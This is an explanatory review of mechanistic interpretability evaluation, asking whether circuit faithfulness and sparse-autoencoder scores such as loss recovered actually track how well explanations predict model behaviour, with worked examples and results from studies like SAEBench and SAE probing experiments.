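# Do loss-recovered and faithfulness scores track how well mechanistic explanations predict a model's behaviour?

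## The scores, the predictions, and what it means for one to track the other

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. The resulting account of which parts compute what is called a mechanistic explanation. There is no known correct explanation of a trained network to check this account against, so researchers usually grade it with a number. They strip the network down to the parts the explanation identifies as important, run what is left on familiar data, and measure how closely it matches the original network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists predicting and controlling behaviour among the field's aims, but a close match on familiar data guarantees neither.

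A small experiment with brackets shows the gap. It used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. Each layer contains one or more attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position it can draw information from, and gives most weight to the positions whose keys best fit the query. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better.

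Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with twenty bracket types, nested up to ten deep. The attention head in the second layer matches brackets by attending to the most recent one still open. They simplified this head in three ways, two of which matter here, and each amounts to a claim about how the head works. To test the claim that only a few directions in the keys and queries matter, they used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these vectors vary most, and discarded the rest. To test the claim that the head in effect attends to a single position, they moved all the attention weight to the position with the largest weight.

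On bracket patterns the network had seen in training, the first version needed only four of 32 directions to match the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. The single-place version was also faithful on those patterns, and it stayed faithful on patterns the network had never seen. On sequences nested deeper than any in training, the original network is right about 75% of the time. A version with eight directions did worse, failing at depths of eleven and twelve where the original often succeeded, while the single-place version did slightly better than the original. A researcher relying on the eight-direction version would therefore expect the network to fail at shallower depths than it does, and one relying on the single-place version would slightly overestimate its accuracy. Neither error was apparent from the scores on familiar brackets. These results come from one head in a tiny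 network, and the overestimate is small.

Inputs like those an explanation was built on are called in-distribution. Inputs that differ from them systematically are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. The deep brackets were new to both the network and the explanation, but an input can be OOD for an explanation and ordinary for the model. The input can also change while the task stays the same. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, whether an item's price fell between two bounds. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign doesn't change the right answer, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. Typos lowered it to 80%.

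### Ablation, dictionaries and circuits

Most of the scores use ablation, which replaces an activation with an uninformative value to remove its influence. The replacement may be zero, the activation's average over many inputs, or its value on another input. If the output barely changes, the activation probably contributed little to this behaviour, though the same result can occur when a backup elsewhere in the network takes over.

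Activations are hard to interpret directly, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope it stands for one recognisable thing. Ablating an activation raises the model's loss. The usual score for an SAE, loss recovered, is the share of that increase that is removed when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the ablated activation.

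A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the explanation, carries out a task. The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in the language model GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task and the three-step algorithm it is supposed to implement: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one left over. A circuit's faithfulness score measures how closely it reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

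Researchers also score claims about the algorithm itself. Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often swapping an internal variable between two inputs changes the output as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. All of these are proxy metrics, which are easy to compute and stand in for a quality that is hard to measure.

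### What an explanation can predict

"Prediction" has two meanings here. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that in machine learning a prediction is what a model outputs, whereas in science it is a testable expectation about what should happen under stated conditions. The scientific sense is the one that matters for judging explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) even requires a mechanistic explanation to make testable predictions to count as valid. Those predictions could be about at least three different things, and an explanation can predict one of them well without predicting the others.

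The most natural thing to predict is the model's output on new inputs. Suppose the earlier IOI example also mentions that Mary was happy before John hands over the drink, so that both names occur twice. The IOI algorithm removes every repeated name, which here leaves none, so anyone reasoning from it would expect the model to be unable to pick the right one. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that GPT-2 small still prefers the right name about 89% of the time. They also ran the circuit on such prompts with the rest of the network ablated, and its performance was nearly perfect. The same explanation therefore underestimates the model's performance when a person reasons from the algorithm, and overestimates it when the circuit is run. Anyone who reports that an explanation "predicts well" needs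 to say who or what made the prediction.

Forecasts also need a baseline, because a person who has never seen the explanation can often guess that a competent model will get an easy prompt right. Barez and colleagues therefore define explanation utility as the probability that people correctly predict the model's behaviour on held-out inputs with the explanation, minus the probability that they do so without it. Testing on held-out inputs is less demanding than testing on OOD inputs, since a held-out prompt can come from the same template as all the others.

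An explanation may instead predict what happens when someone changes a value inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of why this is a separate test. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X. One researcher proposes the circuit containing only A, another proposes the circuit containing only B, and each ablates the excluded node to 0. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, so testing new inputs cannot distinguish them. If someone forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0 because it excludes A. Forcing B to 1 refutes the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts both results correctly.

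*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. The missing node may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs, but it matters a great deal to someone who plans to switch off A and expects the behaviour to stop.

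The remaining candidate is success on a practical task, such as removing a bias or repairing a class of errors. Lee and colleagues cite SAEs trained on programming data, where promoting the latents related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text) improved the model on problems that required regular expressions. Here too, downstream usefulness is the improvement over the best simple alternative, and a correct explanation can still help less than a simple method that explains nothing.

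Huang and colleagues give evidence that these kinds of success don't always occur together in a real model. In Llama 3 8B, they found representations in earlier layers with high IIA, meaning that swapping them changed the output much as hypothesized, but these representations predicted poorly whether the model's answer would be correct. They suggest this is probably because the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

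### Tracking as agreement between two rankings

A score tracks predictive success if ranking several explanations of the same behaviour by the score gives the same order as ranking them by how well they predict, in whichever of the three senses applies. The definition uses order because people usually need to choose between explanations. A faithfulness of 0.9 is not meant to imply that 90% of an explanation's predictions are correct.

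The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It throws away the values, keeps the ranks, and runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). Without ties the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here are five explanations with invented numbers:

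| Explanation | Score on familiar inputs | Rank by score | Correct forecasts on OOD inputs | Rank by forecasts | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 1 | 70% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0.96 | 2 | 78% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.93 | 3 | 74% | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.85 | 4 | 62% | 4 | 0 |
| E | 0.60 | 5 | 51% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The high overall figure comes from D and E, which are poor by both measures. Among A, B and C alone the correlation is −0.5, and the explanation with the best score is only third best at forecasting. A study that includes enough bad explanations will find a correlation, but that correlation is little help in choosing between the good ones. With only five items, a random ordering would also reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orderings).

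Barez and colleagues recommend a rank correlation (or Pearson's, which measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line) for comparing the importance that a method assigns to components with the effect of intervening on those components. This tests the importance scores within one explanation but doesn't show which of several explanations to believe.

The idea of "pairwise misranking" in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) comes closer to tracking. A pair is misranked when faithfulness favours one of two equally large circuits although the other better reproduces the model on held-out data. In the table, two of the ten pairs are misranked, A against B and A against C. The paper constructs such pairs with controlled edits, so the problem does not depend on a bad search algorithm. The worry is older than the work on circuits. In simulations with simpler predictive models, *Human-in-the-Loop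 Interpretability Prior* (2018) took the best model by one measure of interpretability and looked up its rank by another. Choosing the wrong measure could rank the truly best model far too low.

### How tracking fails

A score saturates when every serious candidate is at or near the maximum. It can then no longer rank them, and if all of them tie exactly, ρ is undefined. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). The network was small enough for them to enumerate the possible circuits, and many different circuits matched it without error. They also tested two rival algorithms by IIA and found perfect implementations of both. Real models rarely give perfect ties, but Huang and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 3 8B. Representations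 with higher IIA were generally better at predicting whether an answer was correct, until IIA came close to 1, where further increases did not improve prediction.

A score can also depend on an arbitrary choice in the measurement. In the network with two copying nodes, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all score perfectly if excluded nodes are ablated to 0. If excluded nodes are ablated to 1 instead, {A} and {B} output 1 whatever the input, which is wrong half the time if 0 and 1 are equally common. {A, B} still scores perfectly because it excludes nothing. The replacement value therefore decides whether the score distinguishes the complete account from the partial ones, and nothing about the network determines which value to use. Published work on circuits uses zeros, averages and values from other inputs. Loss recovered involves the same kind of choice, since Barez and colleagues allow zeros,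 averages or random noise for its baseline.

Researchers may also compute the score on the wrong inputs. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates into Spanish, with training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron makes the output masculine. "It detects doctors" and "it detects men" explain that data equally well, but only the first implies a bias, and only sentences that break the pattern can show which is right. Circuits are vulnerable to this problem because researchers search for them using a chosen set of example inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits existing methods find fail to generalise to out-of-distribution data.

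A circuit can fail to predict a model's mistakes even on a familiar task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compared IOI circuits with GPT-2 small and found that they gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. In a follow-up, restoring some attention heads that a circuit had left out raised its agreement on the errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on the correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. A researcher who scored only the prompts the model gets right would have ranked the expanded circuit slightly below the original.

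## Loss recovered: how it is computed and what it cannot see

Researchers train an SAE to copy a model's activations, but a close copy can still lose information that later layers need. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the copy replaces the original activations. Computing it takes three forward passes over the same tokens. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens held out from the SAE's training data.

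The first run leaves the model untouched and gives its average next-token loss, L_original. In the second run, the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the activation at one layer, the remaining layers carry on from there, and the average loss is L_SAE. In the third, a vector of zeros takes the activation's place, which gives L_ablated. Then

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

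*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the equivalent form 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original). An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs its inputs perfectly scores 100%.

Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats per token for the original model, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The score is (12.0 − 3.3) / (12.0 − 3.0), or 96.7%. If the third run uses the average activation instead of zeros and its loss is 7.0, the score drops to (7.0 − 3.3) / (7.0 − 3.0), or 92.5%, even though the SAE is the same and still raises the model's loss by 0.3 nats per token.

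### Why zeros flatter every SAE

Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Setting it to zero at one layer erases everything the earlier layers computed, including which tokens are in the text, and gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. The resulting loss can be higher than that of uniform guessing. Assigning equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, compared with 12.0 in the example. When the zero-ablation loss is this high, even a poor reconstruction can score well. An SAE that raised the loss from 3.0 to 4.0 nats would make the correct next token about 2.7 times less probable on (geometric) average, but it would still score 88.9%.

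SAEs tested at the same layer of the same model on the same text share L_original and L_ablated, so the baseline squeezes their scores together but does not change their order. Comparisons between layers or models are less reliable. At a layer where zero-ablation raises the loss only to 5.0, an SAE that raises the loss by 0.1 nats scores 95%, which is lower than the 96.7% of the SAE above, even though that one raises the loss by 0.3 nats.

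Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, objected to the zero baseline for this reason. They had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and by the usual formula it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They preferred to report the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction, which was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures are compatible because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. The compute figure is easier to interpret, but calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for comparable models, which people outside the company that trained a model often don't know. The zero baseline is still used, including in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*.

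### What an average hides

Compute-equivalence still depends on the average loss over all tokens, and most of what a safety researcher might want to explain is rare. If a behaviour occurs on one token in 10,000 and the reconstruction raises the loss on those tokens from 0.1 to 5.0 nats, the probability of the right token falls from about 90% to less than 1%, and the behaviour is gone. But the average loss rises by only 4.9 / 10,000, or 0.00049 nats. This lowers the score, which has 9.0 nats in its denominator, by about 0.005 percentage points, from 96.667% to 96.661%. With the mean baseline the drop is 0.012 points. A test set of 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens would contain only about thirteen examples of the behaviour.

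Computing the score on only the affected tokens can reveal the failure. If replacing the activations with zeros also gives a loss of 12.0 on those tokens, the score there is 7.0 / 11.9, or 59%. But this helps only if the researcher already knows which behaviour to look for.

Averaging also affects what an SAE learns, since training minimises an average error with a limited number of latents. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that SAEs trained on broad text use those latents for frequent, generic patterns. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions, and these explained roughly 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same capacity. They also cite an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

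### The companion measures

Papers usually report loss recovered beside a few other numbers. Explained variance compares the reconstruction with the activation directly, without running the rest of the model. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, define it as

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and μ the average activation, and the sums run over tokens. An SAE that always outputs the average scores 0. This measure usually has more room to move than loss recovered. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports 0.720 for a dictionary of 128,000 latents trained on 1.28 billion tokens, and at that budget each doubling of the dictionary adds two to three points.

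Variance explained treats all errors of the same size alike. If the direction that records which name has occurred twice holds 1% of the variance, an SAE can drop it, still score 99%, and break the model's indirect object identification. Errors in directions that later layers ignore lower the score without affecting the model's output. In practice, squared error and the rise in the model's loss are often related. When Gao and colleagues varied the dictionary size with the number of active latents fixed, the two were related by a clean power law. This relation broke in some cases, such as when they changed the number of active latents after training.

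KL divergence corrects a different problem, which is that next-token loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 30%, and with the reconstruction it gives "Mary" 60% and "him" 30%. If the next token is "Mary", the loss is unchanged. KL divergence compares the full distributions, so it is greater than zero. Researchers usually convert it into a score by taking 1 minus the ratio of the divergence with the reconstruction to the divergence with zeros, so the zero baseline inflates this score too.

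The last companion metric is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Fidelity scores can't be compared meaningfully without it, because an SAE that is allowed to use more latents has more numbers to describe the same activation. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the activation's length, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. The ranking of two designs can also depend on L0. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared its own SAE design on GPT-2 with TopK, a common design that keeps only the strongest latents. On biomedical questions, TopK recovered slightly more of the loss with four or fewer active latents, and the paper's design recovered more with eight or more.

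Dictionary size needs the same control. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent but explain nothing. Papers therefore tend to plot fidelity against L0 for dictionaries of one size, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE tests, treats that curve as necessary but not sufficient.

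### Good reconstructions with the wrong contents

Fixing L0 makes the comparison fairer, but it can also favour the wrong dictionary. For example, the activation for the token "short" might have one component for starting with S and another for everything else about the word. A dictionary with a separate latent for each component needs two active latents to reconstruct it. A dictionary with one latent pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with one active latent, which leaves another free for something else. In the second dictionary, the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short", a problem called feature absorption, and anyone who relies on its label will make wrong predictions about that token. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified case with two latents, that the usual per-token sparsity rules favour the absorbed version when the reconstructions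 are equally good.

Toy models, whose true features the researcher chooses, confirm that this is possible. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) builds an SAE from the correct features and finds that it looks worse on the standard plot of reconstruction against sparsity than trained SAEs that mix features together. In another toy setting, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) finds that SAEs learn to reconstruct their inputs within a few thousand training updates, while their directions align with the true features slowly and incompletely.

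Real language models have no list of true features, but Jin and colleagues measured absorption directly, along with loss recovered and the KL score, for five SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 60 to 120 latents active, loss recovered had saturated for four of the five designs, at 1 or more. Taken literally, a score of 1 or more means that the model predicted text at least as well from the reconstruction as from its own activation. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves, scored below 1.

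The KL scores confirm that the outputs had changed, but they hardly separate the designs either. Jin and colleagues repeated the training of four of them five times with 100 active latents:

| Design | KL score (higher is better) | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| C2R | 0.963 | 0.066 |
| Batch TopK | 0.962 | 0.191 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.082 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.036 |

When the designs are ranked from best to worst on each measure, using unrounded scores, the rank correlation between KL score and absorption is −0.4. Four designs are far too few to establish that the order is reversed, but the design with the least absorption ranks last by KL score. On Llama 3 8B, KL scores are also nearly equal (0.985 to 0.986) while absorption varies fourfold.

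Two SAEs can also have nearly the same loss recovered when most of their latents differ. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, even the 5-million-token SAEs came close to the reference in loss recovered. But for one common SAE design, only 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. A mismatch doesn't show which SAE is wrong, because the reference is not a ground truth and earlier work had found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts also learn different latents. Still, researchers using the two SAEs could give different explanations of the same model with nearly the same score.

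Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on the outputs of two image encoders, BiomedParse and DINOv3, and of a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, which contains nothing learned. They used 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. They measured reconstruction by R², which is essentially explained variance, and tested how well the SAE latents could be used for simple anatomical classification, scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

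| Encoder | R² across 32 SAE settings | Classification from SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 90.2% of the original embedding's AUC of 0.907 (best setting) |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 93.0% of the original embedding's AUC of 0.912 (best setting) |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | AUC 0.606–0.651 |

Some SAEs trained on the random encoder reconstructed better than any SAE trained on DINOv3, though their latents were far less useful for classification. Wesp and colleagues conclude that reconstruction fidelity is an insufficient proxy for semantic usefulness. That is fair, but the SAEs may not be the cause. A random encoder probably gives them little anatomical information to keep, so even an accurate reconstruction would contain little. The result concerns explained variance in image models, where there was no next-token loss to recover. It also doesn't show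 that fidelity fails to predict which SAEs trained on the same encoder are more useful.

### What the score is good for

A bad score is more informative than a good one. If the loss doubles when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, the SAE has lost information that matters a lot to the model's predictions, and an explanation built only from its latents must be missing it. Explained variance can also be quite sensitive. In all 30 comparisons in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it separated fully trained SAEs from ones with parts frozen at random values.

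In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) work out what a good score can guarantee by deriving an upper bound on the original model's expected loss. The bound adds together the loss of the model running on the reconstruction, the average gap between that loss and the original model's, a penalty for inputs that need latents absent from a calibration sample, and allowances for sampling error. They take the absolute value of the gap on each sequence, so improvements on some sequences cannot cancel deterioration on others, as they can in loss recovered. The bound was informative for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, but only in the sense that it was lower than the loss from guessing uniformly. It assumes that new text comes from the same distribution as the test text, and they make no claim about the meaning or causal role of individual latents.

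When text or images differ from the SAE's training data, reconstruction error can show that the SAE is no longer reliable. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses SAE latents to adjust the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so that it classifies images better. On images unlike the training data, the same adjustment can make CLIP worse. The method therefore measures the fraction of variance the SAE leaves unexplained, which requires only the new images and no labels. A value above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than always outputting the average. When the fraction is too high, the method uses the unmodified model instead. This moved accuracy back towards that of unmodified CLIP where the adjustment would have done harm, and kept most of the gains where the reconstruction was reliable.

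## Do better SAE scores mean better results on practical tasks?

High reconstruction error can be a reason not to rely on an SAE. Researchers also use reconstruction scores to choose between SAEs, which assumes that the SAE with the better score will be better for whatever they want to do with it. Most papers on new SAE designs rest on the same assumption.

Critics of SAEs claim that the usual scores are bad at ranking SAEs, and that SAEs do worse than simple methods at practical tasks, however good their scores are. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose five SAEs detect spam with accuracies from 80% to 88%, in exactly the order of their loss recovered, while a plain classifier reaches 94%. The score ranks the SAEs perfectly (ρ = 1), but the classifier is more accurate than all of them. If the SAEs' accuracies instead ran from 95% to 99%, in an order unrelated to loss recovered,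 every SAE would beat the classifier, but the score wouldn't help in choosing one.

### The eight metrics of SAEBench

*SAEBench* mostly tests the claim about ranking. The researchers trained over 200 SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. They compared seven designs: ReLU (the original), TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. They trained every design on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, using dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. They then scored the SAEs on loss recovered and seven other metrics.

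Automated interpretability measures whether a latent's meaning can be put into words. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which of fourteen shuffled passages activate the latent. Ten of these are random, and four are chosen because the latent fires on them. The score is the accuracy of the predictions. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 71% (10 of 14), so the useful range of scores is narrow.

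Sparse probing checks whether the SAE has a latent for a concept chosen in advance. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict something about the input, such as the profession described in a biography or the language of a document. The benchmark has 35 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, it averages each latent's activation over the text, picks the latent whose average differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a probe on that latent alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on held-out texts. The benchmark repeats the test with two and five latents.

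The absorption metric tests for feature absorption using the first letters of words. The benchmark trains ordinary probes on the model's activations to find a direction for each first letter, then finds the SAE latents that best predict that letter. For each token that the ordinary probe classifies correctly, it calculates what share of the SAE's representation of that direction comes from other latents. If the "starts with S" latent contributes one unit on "short" and other latents contribute three, the token's absorption score is 3/4. The final score is the average over tokens.

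Spurious correlation removal (SCR) imitates a repair job. A linear classifier learns to tell professors from nurses on a dataset in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it picks up gender as well as profession. The benchmark finds the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, sets a fixed number of them (20 in the main results) to zero, and tests the profession classifier on a balanced dataset. Then

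SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

where A_biased is the classifier's accuracy before the repair, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the right concept. If these are 60%, 81% and 95%, the score is 0.21 / 0.35, or 0.6. The repair has achieved 60% of the possible improvement.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to several classes. The benchmark trains one probe for each of five professions, including dentist and architect. Zeroing the latents that matter most for "dentist" should lower the accuracy of the dentist probe without affecting the other four. TPP is the average drop in accuracy of the targeted probes minus the average drop of the others. If the targeted probes lose 25 percentage points and the others lose one, the score is 0.24.

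RAVEL tests the same kind of separation through the model's answers. The aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French. The benchmark encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, learns which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. The score averages how well the intended attribute is changed and how well the other attributes are preserved. A supervised method trained for this task scores 0.87, which gives an idea of what is achievable.

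Unlearning is the metric closest to something a company might want to do. The benchmark selects latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. It keeps only the settings under which the model still answers at least 99% of the questions it originally got right in unrelated subjects such as geography and US history. The SAE's score is the lowest accuracy the model reaches under those settings on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the available unlearning test sets, so this metric relies on a single test set.

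### Which SAEs loss recovered ranks correctly

*SAEBench* concludes that gains on proxy metrics "do not reliably translate to better practical performance". Its evidence comes from comparing groups of SAEs, and it gives no correlation coefficient between loss recovered and the other metrics.

Matryoshka SAEs are the main example of a design that does better on practical tasks despite worse reconstruction. At L0 below 100, the seven designs rank on reconstruction, from best to worst, as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. But among the largest dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, with L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka scores best on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, although the *SAEBench* web page describes it as only "near best" for sparse probing. It leads by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. Jin and colleagues' results for the same layer show the same pattern.

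A likely reason is that Matryoshka's nested training encourages the SAE to keep latents for broad concepts. In other designs, a larger dictionary can split a broad concept into many narrow ones.

Matryoshka SAEs' advantage is mostly in keeping concepts separate. They win on five metrics, but unlearning is not one of them. The advantage often disappears at L0 above 200. On Pythia-160M they have no SCR advantage, which the authors attribute to the small model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions.

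ReLU SAEs recover the least loss of any design, and they also do worst on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. However, the largest ReLU SAEs with L0 above 200 do best on probing with a single latent. Loss recovered is much less useful for comparing the better designs. For example, Gated SAEs recover more of the loss than P-anneal SAEs, but P-anneal SAEs consistently have less absorption.

The reversal is clearer when dictionary size changes. As dictionaries grow from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improve for every design. But absorption gets worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR gets worse for most. For most designs, the pattern remained when the number of zeroed latents was varied from 5 to 500, so it probably isn't just a result of 20 latents being a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The pattern also appears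 on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind with dictionaries of up to a million latents, so it is unlikely to be noise from one batch of training runs.

Whether the score ranks SAEs correctly therefore depends on how they differ:

| Change to the SAE | Loss recovered | Effect on other metrics |
|---|---|---|
| More active latents (higher L0) | Improves | RAVEL, TPP and absorption improve; latents are often harder to interpret |
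| Larger dictionary | Improves | Absorption worsens, and SCR worsens for most designs |
| ReLU replaced by a newer design | Improves | Absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP improve |
| TopK replaced by Matryoshka | Worsens slightly | Absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP improve at L0 of 40–200 |

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about ranking separately in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training probes on the latents of SAEs of eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs generally reconstruct better at the same L0. Probes trained on them also performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for the tasks people care about. Their caution is appropriate because results this noisy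 can't rule out a trend.

Tests on artificial data with known features avoid some of this noise. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The result doesn't show how much the missing features would matter for any particular task.

### Probes on SAE latents against ordinary probes

Testing whether SAEs lose to simple methods requires a different kind of experiment, one that compares them with a strong competitor. Kantamneni and Engels's team chose probing because researchers already use probes to detect properties they care about, such as deception. They also had reason to expect SAEs to help. If an SAE turns an activation into a list of meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to overfit a small or noisy training set.

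They ran 113 yes-or-no datasets through Gemma 2 9B and replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the tasks are hard, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines, which included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, used the model's activations directly. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

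Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data. They measured the test AUC of the method kept, first with only the ordinary methods available and then with SAE probes added. They called this the "quiver of arrows". If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test AUC. The researchers did not simply count which method scored higher on each test set, because with many SAE probes to choose from, one would sometimes win by luck.

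With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average AUC fell slightly. This was expected, because an SAE discards some information and a large balanced dataset gives an ordinary probe all it needs. The harder conditions were supposed to favour SAEs:

- For scarce data, they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024. For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the practitioner picked them on up to 40 datasets.
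- For label noise, they flipped up to half of the labels. The validation labels were now unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did not do better.
- For covariate shift, which makes the test inputs OOD, they used eight datasets with changes such as translation into another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probe.

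The translation case shows how an SAE-based explanation can fail. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in an English sentence. A single SAE latent, automatically described as "mentions of living rooms", did this with an AUC of 0.99. On sentences translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Someone who trusted the description would have made poor predictions in French.

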